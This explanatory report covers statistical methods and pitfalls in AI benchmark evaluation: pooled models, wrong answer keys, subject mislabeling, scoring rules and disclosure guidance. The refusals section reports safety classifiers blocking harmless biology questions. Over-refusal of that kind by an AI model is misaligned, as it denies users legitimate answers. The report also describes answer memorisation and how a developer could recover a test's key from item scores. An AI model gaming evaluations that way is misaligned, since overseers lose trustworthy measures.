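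HiBayES arranges results in levels, such as models, fields and the benchmarks within each field. In one of its examples, the probability that model $m$ gets a question right on benchmark $k$ in field $f$ is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\mu+u_m+v_{mf}+w_{mfk})$$

The overall level is $\mu$. The other terms are the model's departure from that level, its further departure in the field, and its departure on the particular benchmark. Like NIST's mixed model, HiBayES treats these departures as draws from bell curves, so a weak result on one coding test also lowers the model's estimate for another coding test and, to a lesser extent, for reasoning.

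Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Weighting every question equally would give an average of about 78%, because there are far more reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two fields, so it weights fields roughly equally.

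They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o was clearly ahead on two of them. On the data science test DS-1000, its 95% range was 47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the reading test BoolQ, the ranges were 80% to 83% and 75% to 78%. Ordinary significance tests also found these two differences. Pooling makes little difference when each benchmark has 1,000 or more questions.

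It matters more with small samples, and so do the starting assumptions. In this example, the starting assumption is that departures are small, typically about 2.5 percentage points for a model scoring near 50%. Enough data can change that assumption. If the spread stayed at 2.5 points, a result from 19 questions would get less than 5% of the weight, and a specialist model would look almost the same as the other models. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking that such assumptions produce sensible predictions before fitting the data.

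Their rule for equivalence can also mislead when data are scarce. Two models count as equivalent if one's 95% range lies inside the other's. A model that gets 13 of 19 questions right has a range of about 46% to 85% before any pooling. A model that gets 720 of 1,000 right has a range of about 69% to 75%, so the two would count as equivalent, even though the first model's true accuracy could easily be 50%.

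### BenchMIRT and several abilities in one benchmark

A single factor per model cannot show that a benchmark mixes different abilities. *BenchMIRT*, a method from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives each model several abilities and estimates how much each question depends on them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the general approach, called multidimensional item response theory. With two abilities, a simple form is

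$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(k_1\theta_1+k_2\theta_2-D)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's abilities, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the question's dependence on them, and $D$ is its difficulty. A physics question that also needs difficult algebra might have high values for both $k_1$ and $k_2$.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety, and repeating it gave the same two. The table shows how these abilities correlate with scores on seven of the benchmarks. Higher values on the safety scale mean less safe behaviour, so benchmarks that reward safe behaviour have negative correlations with it.

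| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |

BBQ's questions are designed to tempt models into relying on stereotypes, but its scores follow general reasoning much more closely than they follow safety. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing model rankings. A low score may therefore reflect poor reasoning about the situations in the questions rather than bias.

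The question-level estimates also show differences within a benchmark. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 250 are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too readily. Results on these depend more on general reasoning, while results on the harmful prompts depend more on safety. The harmless prompts make up only 11% of the benchmark, so its overall score mostly reflects the harmful ones. Similarly, HarmBench's copyright questions are much less closely related to safety than its other questions.

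*BenchMIRT* correctly predicted whether a model would get a held-back question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. But the plain average score was slightly better than *BenchMIRT* at ranking models on held-back questions, according to Ai2. The extra detail from *BenchMIRT* is more useful for finding out what a benchmark measures than for improving its ranking of models.

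*BenchMIRT* does not settle whether law and physics require different abilities. Its two abilities are the main patterns across ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, and Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities. The same method might find separate subject abilities if the set included several large benchmarks each for law, physics and mathematics. The models in the study all date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might give different results.

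## Subject scores distorted by wrong answer keys, refusals and loose labels

Adding questions to a test narrows its margin of error but doesn't remove errors that the questions share. If a third of a subject's official answers are wrong, ten times as many questions from the same source will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Refusals, wrong subject labels, leaked questions and inconsistent scoring rules cause the same kind of error. These problems usually affect some subjects more than others, so they can make a model look weak in a subject where it is strong or hide a real difference between two models.

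### Wrong answers in MMLU

An answer key is the list of answers that evaluators treat as correct. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) checked the key for 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen experts judged whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. They looked up the question's original source where they could find it.

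Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of 100 questions. About 30 had a wrong answer key (the paper gives both 30% and 33%), and most of the other flawed questions were unclear. The experts also found flaws in 26% of the questions on logical fallacies, more than 20% in college chemistry, and more than 10% in several other subjects, including professional law and formal logic. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed, which is lower than the 9% in their sample because the larger subjects have lower error rates.

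Many of the errors probably arose when the students who compiled MMLU copied questions from other sources. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the original option D disappeared. The experts' judgments are also less certain in some subjects. Their agreement was 1.0 for formal logic but 0.67 for virology, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

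Gema and colleagues then compared ten leading models of 2024, which scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions and between 86% and 93% on only the sound ones. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a tie for first. However, only 43 questions were sound, so the gap between 86% and 93% is just three correct answers. Removing the flawed questions shows that the models are much better at virology than their original scores suggested, but it leaves too few questions to rank them. Faulty answer keys may also partly explain why virology hardly separated the 15 models in Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis.

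### The highest honest score

If a share $e$ of the answer keys is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on those questions. It can therefore score at most $1-e$, which is 67% to 70% in virology. Unclear questions can lower its score further. If it lost all 57 flawed questions, it would score 43%.

Wrong keys also shrink the gaps between models. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of $p$ on four-option questions, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. It will then match a wrong key by luck with probability $(1-p)/3$, so its expected score is

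$$(1-e)\,p+e\,\frac{1-p}{3}$$

If a fraction $e$ of the answer keys are wrong, the measured gap between two models is $1-\tfrac{4}{3}e$ times its true size. With a third of the keys wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score about 61% and 56%. Detecting that difference with 80% power in an unpaired test would take about 1,200 questions per model, compared with about 200 if all the keys were right.

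Near the ceiling, the ranking of models depends mostly on the faulty questions. Models with true accuracies of 100% and 98% would score 67.0% and 65.9%, a difference of about one question in 100. The weaker model would move ahead if it happened to match two more of the wrong keys. Any model that scores well above the ceiling must be matching errors in the key, perhaps because it has memorised them.

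MMLU as a whole is close to this point. A perfect model that was marked wrong on every flawed question would score about 93.5%, and the leading models already score above 90%.

### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit used independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

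The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, report lower figures. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. A stricter rule, which counts a question as wrong if even one expert disagrees with the answer, gives 25%. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from different definitions of an error.

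The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which probably made the problem worse, because models almost always fail a question with a wrong key. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail all of these but only 15% of the sound ones. Questions with wrong keys would then make up 26% of those kept. Human review could remove some of them, but reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

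In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a larger correction after checking all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which does not affect scores. The table gives five models' results on all the text-only questions, then on just those where the question or the answer changed.

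| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 goes from third place to first on the changed questions. The five models stay in the same order on the full exam, although the gaps between them change. Judging by the size of the gains, the changed questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

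The corrections also raised scores on the changed questions most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. The original exam may therefore have made models look worse at physics and biology than they were. For most of the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues could not settle whether the official answer was right, so the error rates in those subjects are still unknown.

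The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several leading models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. Questions selected partly because the models' answers differed from the key are bound to have low scores before correction. The new key may also favour answers the models had already given.

### Refusals scored as errors

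A model can also lose points on a sound question by not answering it. For example, separate automated systems called safety classifiers screen requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic accepts blocking some harmless requests because it considers the possible consequences of misuse catastrophic.

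At launch, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators using the model through its programming interface could either send refused questions to the substitute or count them as wrong. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, published scores for both methods. The first two rows of the table come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, and the third comes from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

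| Model and test | Substitute answers refused questions | Refusals count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

The overall index hardly changes, but the science test score falls by almost 38 points. If Fable 5 was right on about 93% of the GPQA Diamond questions it answered, it must have refused about 80 of the 198 questions (40%). If all 80 were among the 112 biology and chemistry questions, its score in those two subjects would be about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A reader who saw only that score would conclude that the model knew almost no biology or chemistry.

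Neither scoring method measures what Fable 5 knows. With the substitute, the score belongs to two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the substitutes handled 23 of 267 tasks for Fable 5.1, and the six-point drop means they solved 16 of them. Without the substitute, the score combines knowledge with willingness to answer. If a model refuses a share $f$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, then

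$$\text{score}=(1-f)\,a$$

If a model refuses a fraction $f$ of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy $a$, its accuracy had it answered everything could be anywhere from $(1-f)a$ to $(1-f)a+f$. For Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, that range is about 56% to 96%, which is too wide to rank it against other leading models.

Excluding the tasks that a filter interrupted does not fully solve the problem either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the remaining tasks and GPT-5.5 23.8%. But the filters often flagged science tasks, so the comparison gives less evidence about science than about other fields.

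A small experiment shows how much refusals can vary between subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
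| Computer security | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, including the blocked ones. With 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the difference between high school biology and virology, but not the difference between biology and mathematics. The computer security result differs from that of Vals AI, which found that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions. The classifiers may block practical security tasks more often than textbook questions.

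Refusal rates also depend on the software that connects the model to the test. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on SpatialBench-Verified, a biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one program and 16.8% in another. If it got 60% of the answered questions right in both, its scores would be about 30% and 50%, with refusals counted as wrong. Developers can also change the classifiers at any time without changing the model.

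This problem affects some models more than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that most generally available models refused only a minority of legitimate biology requests, usually ones close to dangerous topics. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer is reasonable, because both are equally failures for someone who needs answers about biology. But a claim that one model knows more biology than another needs evidence from questions that both models answered.

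### Questions under the wrong subject

Subject scores also depend on which questions count as part of the subject. BenchHub's automatic subject labels agree with reference labels 87.1% of the time. Labeling questions by their benchmark's name alone would be much less accurate, since *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 65.1% of the English questions fell outside the subjects their benchmark advertised. For instance, ToolBench, a test of software use, contains questions that require knowledge of past basketball teams.

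Suppose that, in the earlier example of Models A and B, 13% of the law questions are mislabeled "physics" and 13% of the physics questions are mislabeled "law". The table shows A's true lead in each subject, then its apparent lead for three mixes of questions.

| Questions | A's lead in "law" | A's lead in "physics" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | +6.0 | −18.0 |
| 350 law, 350 physics | +2.9 | −14.9 |
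| 600 law, 100 physics | +5.4 | −6.7 |
| 100 law, 600 physics | −5.3 | −17.4 |

With equal numbers of questions, A's lead in law falls by half. The distortion is greater when one subject is much smaller than the other. With 600 law questions and 100 in physics, 78 law questions are mislabeled as physics and mixed with only 87 real physics questions, so B's lead in physics shrinks by almost two thirds. In the last row, so many physics questions are mislabeled as law that B appears better at law, although A is actually 6 points ahead. More questions in the same proportions would make that false result look more certain.

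The example assumes that labelling errors are random and only mix these two subjects. In practice, the errors may be concentrated in questions that are hard to classify, and the reference labels may also contain errors.

Some questions also belong to two subjects. BenchHub allows several labels per question, so a question about a drug patent could count towards both law and biology. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but the same answer then raises or lowers both scores. This makes the two subjects look more alike, and their scores are no longer independent evidence about the model.

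### Test questions in the training data

A model may have memorised some of a benchmark's answers if its training data contained them. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% in both law and physics, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the law questions. It will score $0.2+0.8\times0.6=68\%$ in law and 60% in physics. Testing it on new law questions would remove the eight-point difference, but adding more questions from the leaked source would not.

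Wrong answer keys can help detect memorisation, because a model that has never seen the test should do worse on questions whose official answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues compared scores on sound and flawed questions in seven of the subjects with the most errors. Models generally did worse on the flawed questions, but in professional law and formal logic they sometimes did as well or better, which Gema and colleagues see as possible evidence of memorisation.

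Matching a flawed answer key is weaker evidence of leakage in law than in logic. The flawed law questions often assume US law without saying so, and a model that makes the same assumption can match the key without having seen it. Many of the flawed logic questions have wrong answers in the key, so a match is harder to explain without leakage. But the sample had fewer than 20 flawed questions in each subject, so this is only a hint that leakage differs between subjects.

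### Scoring rules in cybersecurity tests

Even when the questions are sound and the labels are correct, two tasks in the same field can give different results because they score answers differently. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used ten models to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They changed one setting at a time, and some changes had very large effects.

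| Model and benchmark | Original setting | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, CTI-Bench (causes of software flaws) | Leave out unreadable answers: 100% | Count them as wrong: 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | Stop at the first line break: 0% | Let the model finish: 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | Allow 5 tokens (pieces of text): 0.3% | Allow 16 tokens: 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | Require an exact match: 0.3% | Accept an answer that starts correctly: 80.0% |

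Gemma scored 100% because only two of its 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct. The service rejected every request to GPT-5.4 because the limit was too low, and the model's 0.3% came from a few letters in the error messages that the scoring program matched to correct answers.

These are the extreme cases. Changing the rule for extracting an answer moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. An evaluator is likely to be suspicious of a score near zero or 100%, but could easily mistake a ten-point error in one subject for a real weakness.

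Different scoring rules can also change rankings on nominally the same task. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether models can identify the group behind a cyberattack. One of CTI-Bench's scoring methods gives credit for aliases and related groups, such as "Fancy Bear" for APT28, while AthenaBench marks each answer as right or wrong. The two benchmarks' rankings of the ten models on this task had a Kendall's tau of only 0.24, so about 38% of model pairs changed order. For rating the severity of software flaws, the tau was 0.29. Berriche and colleagues attribute these disagreements largely to the scoring rules.

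They then ran all eight benchmarks again with settings as uniform as possible. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU's computer security questions, all four models built for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places, and Gemma 4 rose by six. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions does not explain the changes.

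The audit also tried to find wrong keys by flagging questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of the flagged questions. It confirmed an error in 238 and judged the official answer correct in 653. Disagreement among models can therefore help reviewers choose which questions to check, but it is not enough to justify changing a key.

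Berriche and colleagues do not claim that their uniform settings are the only correct ones. They use a language model to extract and judge the answers so that poor formatting, which none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test, doesn't lower the scores. A company whose security software can read only one exact format may have good reason to prefer the stricter scores.

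## What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can take a strict scoring rule, a high refusal rate or a subject with 19 questions into account only if the report mentions it. Official guidance asks for some of this information, but most published results omit it.

### Official guidance

On 30 January 2026 NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, numbered AI 800-2. In the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency describes its guidelines as voluntary and invites comments until 31 March. The last part of the draft covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes or summarizes its three practices:

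- Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. NIST names two sources of chance error, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It warns that the analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format.
- Practice 3.2 covers sharing details and data. Evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". NIST also lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model read and wrote, as an emerging practice.
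- Practice 3.3 covers qualified claims, meaning claims that come with their limits.

According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for claims that do not overgeneralize. None of this wording includes a requirement for a table of scores by subject. Readers could calculate those scores from item-level results if each item had a subject label, but the word "consider" lets the evaluator decide whether to release those results.

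In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups want NIST to ask for separate results by protected class, such as race, sex or disability, when AI systems are used in housing, lending, employment and similar fields. They also want new benchmarks for those fields. Results by protected class serve a different purpose from results by subject, but they become just as uncertain when the groups are small.

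NIST's center for AI evaluation, which wrote the draft as CAISI, is now called CAISSI. In November 2026 it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft on a different kind of test, the uplift study, which measures how much an AI system improves what its users can do.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closer to asking for subject results. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, offers non-binding advice to outside evaluators who run existing tests. The document says they should check whether the ability they want to measure has sub-components and "ensure they are measured separately". But the same sentence allows any other method that keeps the sub-components from distorting the result, so an evaluator could follow the advice without publishing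 a subject table.

The International Network also asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with results. It calls summary statistics such as mean accuracy "insufficient on their own" when explaining why to keep full logs of each test, but does not mention subjects there. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no advice on what an evaluator may claim from an overall score. It refers readers to AI 800-2 for more detail, which it still cites as an initial public draft.

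Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings until a model performs well. The International Network recommends doing this on separate questions from those used for the final score, which makes subject results less certain because it leaves fewer questions for the final test. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. In the median MMLU subject, which has 173 questions, that leaves 35 to 52 for the final test. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, a test that small can reliably detect only a gap of about 17 to 21 points. The Network also notes that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

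The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. Developers choose whether to sign it, but those who do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate three things:

- internal validity, meaning that the result reflects what the evaluators set out to test and not a flaw in the test
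- external validity, meaning that the result also holds in real-world conditions
- reproducibility, meaning that others can repeat the evaluation and get the same result

These requirements do not mention subjects. An overall score that hides a serious weakness in one subject might fail the external validity requirement, depending on how regulators interpret it.

### What developers and evaluators publish

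In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts reading the papers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For 61.2%, the benchmark's creators defined what they were measuring as a combination of several abilities.

The exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators test each component separately, report the sample size, justify its statistical power, and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

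Published results for particular models have similar gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and almost 102,000 results. They note that leaderboards and developers' model cards usually report only a model, a benchmark name and a score. Their system also records which part of the benchmark a score covers. For example, GPT-5's 99.4% "on MATH" was its accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of the MATH-500 test, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

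The researchers checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results, and the maximum length was missing for 95.6%. That setting can matter a great deal, as the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues showed.

Developers disclosed fewer basic settings than outside evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues had results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. The true difference may be smaller, because the records came from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, and may omit settings that a developer gives only in a separate document.

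Readers can rarely check one report against another, because only one party reported results for 98.2% of the combinations studied. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for small and large benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues also scored how much of a 28-field description was available for each benchmark. The median was 10.7%. No benchmark had a link to a preregistration, a plan that evaluators publish before they collect data. These figures measure only whether information is present, so a benchmark with a complete description could still be a poor test. The headline findings do not cover how often reports include subject scores, item counts or confidence intervals.

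### A disclosure list

For evaluations of AI systems that do research, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends that reports state the intended claim, the data version, the scoring method, the sample and the unit over which results are averaged. A report that compares models across subjects needs more detail. It should disclose the following:

1. The number of items in each subject, after any exclusions. Readers can then calculate a margin of error for each subject score, even if the report gives none. If the evaluators set some questions aside for tuning, the size of the whole benchmark would make the scores look more certain than they are.
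2. The weight of each subject and the rule for averaging. A reader whose work has a different mix of subjects can then recalculate the overall score.
3. The difference between the models on shared items, with a confidence interval. For right-or-wrong items, evaluators can also give the number that only the first model got right and the number that only the second got right. With the total number of items, these two counts are enough to calculate the paired standard error, as long as the items are independent.
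4. The number of comparisons and the method of correction. The number should include comparisons that the evaluators made but left out of the report, because each one was another chance to find a false difference.
5. Refusals, missing answers and removed items, by subject. Without these counts, a reader cannot distinguish a model that gets biology questions wrong from one that declines to answer them. The International Network also asks evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on.
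6. The source of the subject labels. Labels may come from question writers, a language model or the name of the original benchmark, and these differ in accuracy. A second person can label a sample of the questions to estimate the error rate.
7. Whether the evaluators chose the subjects before or after seeing the results. A six-point lead in law is stronger evidence if law was the planned comparison than if it was the largest of 57 gaps.
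8. Item-level results, with the score of each model on each item in each run. Readers can use them to check the other entries, divide the subjects differently or allow for questions that share a text.

Results from each run also show how a model fails. The Princeton University researchers point out that two models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. One may always fail the same tasks, so its users can learn to avoid them, while the other fails different tasks each time. The raw data can also reveal errors in the test. When NFHA tested language models that recommended homes to buyers, manual checks found faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

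The list would take little extra work if evaluators kept one data file with a row for each item, model and run. A program can calculate the item counts, differences, intervals and refusal rates from this file. The evaluators would need to state only the averaging rule, the source of the labels, the number of comparisons and when they chose the subjects. Ease of use matters because developers have historically not adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, as Reuel and colleagues note.

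### A model report for Models A and B

The table applies the list to Models A and B, which answered the same 1,000 questions. The accuracies come from the earlier example. The counts of questions that only one model got right are invented, and those for law also come from that example.

| Result | Items | Model A | Model B | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead in points (95% interval) | $p$-value |
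|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 600 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 48 | 12 | +6.0 (+3.5 to +8.5) | under 0.001 |
| Biology | 300 | 80.0% | 82.0% | 24 | 30 | −2.0 (−6.8 to +2.8) | 0.50 |
| Physics | 100 | 60.0% | 78.0% | 6 | 24 | −18.0 (−28.1 to −7.9) | 0.001 |
| Question-weighted average | 1,000 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 78 | 66 | +1.2 (−1.1 to +3.5) | 0.31 |
| Subject-weighted average | 1,000 | 76.7% | 81.3% | | | −4.7 (−8.5 to −0.8) | 0.017 |

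The intervals use the paired formula. The subject $p$-values come from the exact McNemar test, which gives the chance that fair coin tosses would split the disagreements at least this unevenly. The $p$-values for the two averages use the normal approximation. The evaluators would publish the table with these notes, whose details are also invented:

- The main score weights every question equally, so law supplies 60% of it, biology 30% and physics 10%. A leads on this score whenever the biology share plus three times the physics share is below 75%.
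- We made five comparisons, all shown in the table, and corrected them with Holm's method.
- Model A refused nine biology questions, which we marked as wrong. Model B refused none.
- We removed eight law questions with wrong answer keys before testing either model.
- The question writers chose the subject labels. A second person labelled 200 questions without seeing those labels and agreed on 194.
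- We chose the three subjects and both averages before testing. Each model answered each question once, and no two questions share a text.
- A data file gives both models' results on every item.

The note on comparisons matters for one conclusion, whether B's lead on the subject-weighted average is significant. Holm's method first accepts the differences in law and physics as significant. It then compares the unrounded $p$-value for the subject-weighted average, 0.0169, with a threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so B's lead just misses significance. If the evaluators had planned the question-weighted average as a separate main test and corrected only the other four comparisons, the threshold would have been 0.025 and B's lead would have been significant. A reader who did not know the number of comparisons could not tell which conclusion was right.

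Suppose Model B correctly answered eight of the nine biology questions that Model A refused. On the 291 questions that both models answered, A got 240 right and B got 238. B's two-point lead in biology therefore comes entirely from A's refusals and is not evidence that B is better at biology.

A single measure of uneven performance could not replace the table. HARMONY, for instance, gives both models the same value.

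### An overstated claim and a supported one

A developer could use the results to claim:

> Model A is more capable than Model B, scoring 84.0% to 82.8% across law, biology and physics.

Both scores are correct, but they do not support the claim. The 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance, and it depends on law supplying 60% of the questions. Readers would also not learn that A is 18 points behind in physics. Even a clear lead would apply only to three subjects, too few to support a claim about general capability.

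The data support this longer claim:

> On 1,000 questions, 60% of them about law, the overall scores of Models A and B are too close to show which is better. Model A was 6 points more accurate in law (95% interval 3.5 to 8.5), and Model B was 18 points more accurate in physics (7.9 to 28.1). The biology results do not show which model is better in that subject. Model B scored 4.7 points higher when the three subjects counted equally, but after correction for five comparisons this difference was just short of statistical significance.

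The intervals in this claim are for generalized accuracy, as NIST's AI 800-3 defines it. A claim about these 1,000 questions alone could be more certain, because Model A answered 12 more of them correctly, although a repeat run might change the count. The report should state whether its intervals are for generalized or benchmark accuracy.

### Objections to publishing subject results

A developer can advertise only the subjects that its model wins, some of them by chance, and a long subject table makes this easier. Leaving the table out of a report does not prevent it, because the developer still has the subject results and can quote the best ones, while readers cannot see the rest.

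Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing a few subject groups before the test and reporting their results first. With four groups instead of 57 subjects, a developer's chance of finding at least one false win over an equally good rival falls from about 76% to about 10%. Each group would also have many more questions than a single subject, which makes smaller gaps detectable. If MMLU's 14,042 questions were split into four equal groups, evaluators could reliably detect a gap of about 2.1 points in each group, assuming that the models disagree on 20% of the questions.

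Scores for broad groups of subjects, like overall scores, can hide differences between the subjects they combine. A law firm learns little from a score that combines law with history and philosophy. The data file should therefore still include the results for every subject, and anyone who quotes a subject's result from it should say how many subjects they looked at.

Another objection is that scores on subjects with few questions mislead readers without statistical training, who may take 95% on 19 questions as firm evidence. Many such readers now use evaluation results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to consider these readers because the results increasingly inform certification, regulation and insurance. Every policy specialist Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that people in their field need clear conclusions and have little time for technical details.

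A suppression threshold would keep the least certain subject scores out of the main table. For example, evaluators could require at least 97 questions per subject, which keeps the 95% margin of error within ten points even at 50% accuracy, where it is widest. All 57 subjects in the original MMLU test would meet this requirement, but none of the three in GPQA Diamond would. The threshold should depend on the number of questions rather than the calculated margin, because the usual formula gives a perfect score a margin of zero. Under a margin-based rule, a model's biology score on GPQA Diamond would be shown if it got all 19 questions right.

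Suppressing scores can also hide real weaknesses. GPQA Diamond's 86 physics questions are too few to detect a three-point gap, but they would usually reveal a 25-point gap, which many users would want to know about. Evaluators can keep the suppressed scores in the data file and replace them in the main table with a sentence such as "This test has too few physics questions for a precise score." Reuel and colleagues' system similarly shows a plain-language summary first and lets readers switch to a research view of the same record for technical details.

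A more serious objection is that publishing item-level data could reveal the test's questions and answers, which developers may then train on, deliberately or not. Transcripts are particularly risky because they usually contain the questions. The International Network advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private where possible, and Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items for future tests.

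Most of the disclosures on the list do not require publishing the questions. A file with each question's random ID, its subject and each model's score on it is enough to calculate every difference and interval for Models A and B. If some questions share a text, the file also needs an ID for each text.

The random item numbers matter because developers may already have the questions. Evaluators often send them to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer could record the questions and the model's answers. If the developer could also match each answer to a published score, it could work out the answer key to a four-option test in at most three rounds by trying a different option after each wrong answer. Changing the item numbers for every release and limiting the number of rounds would make this much harder.

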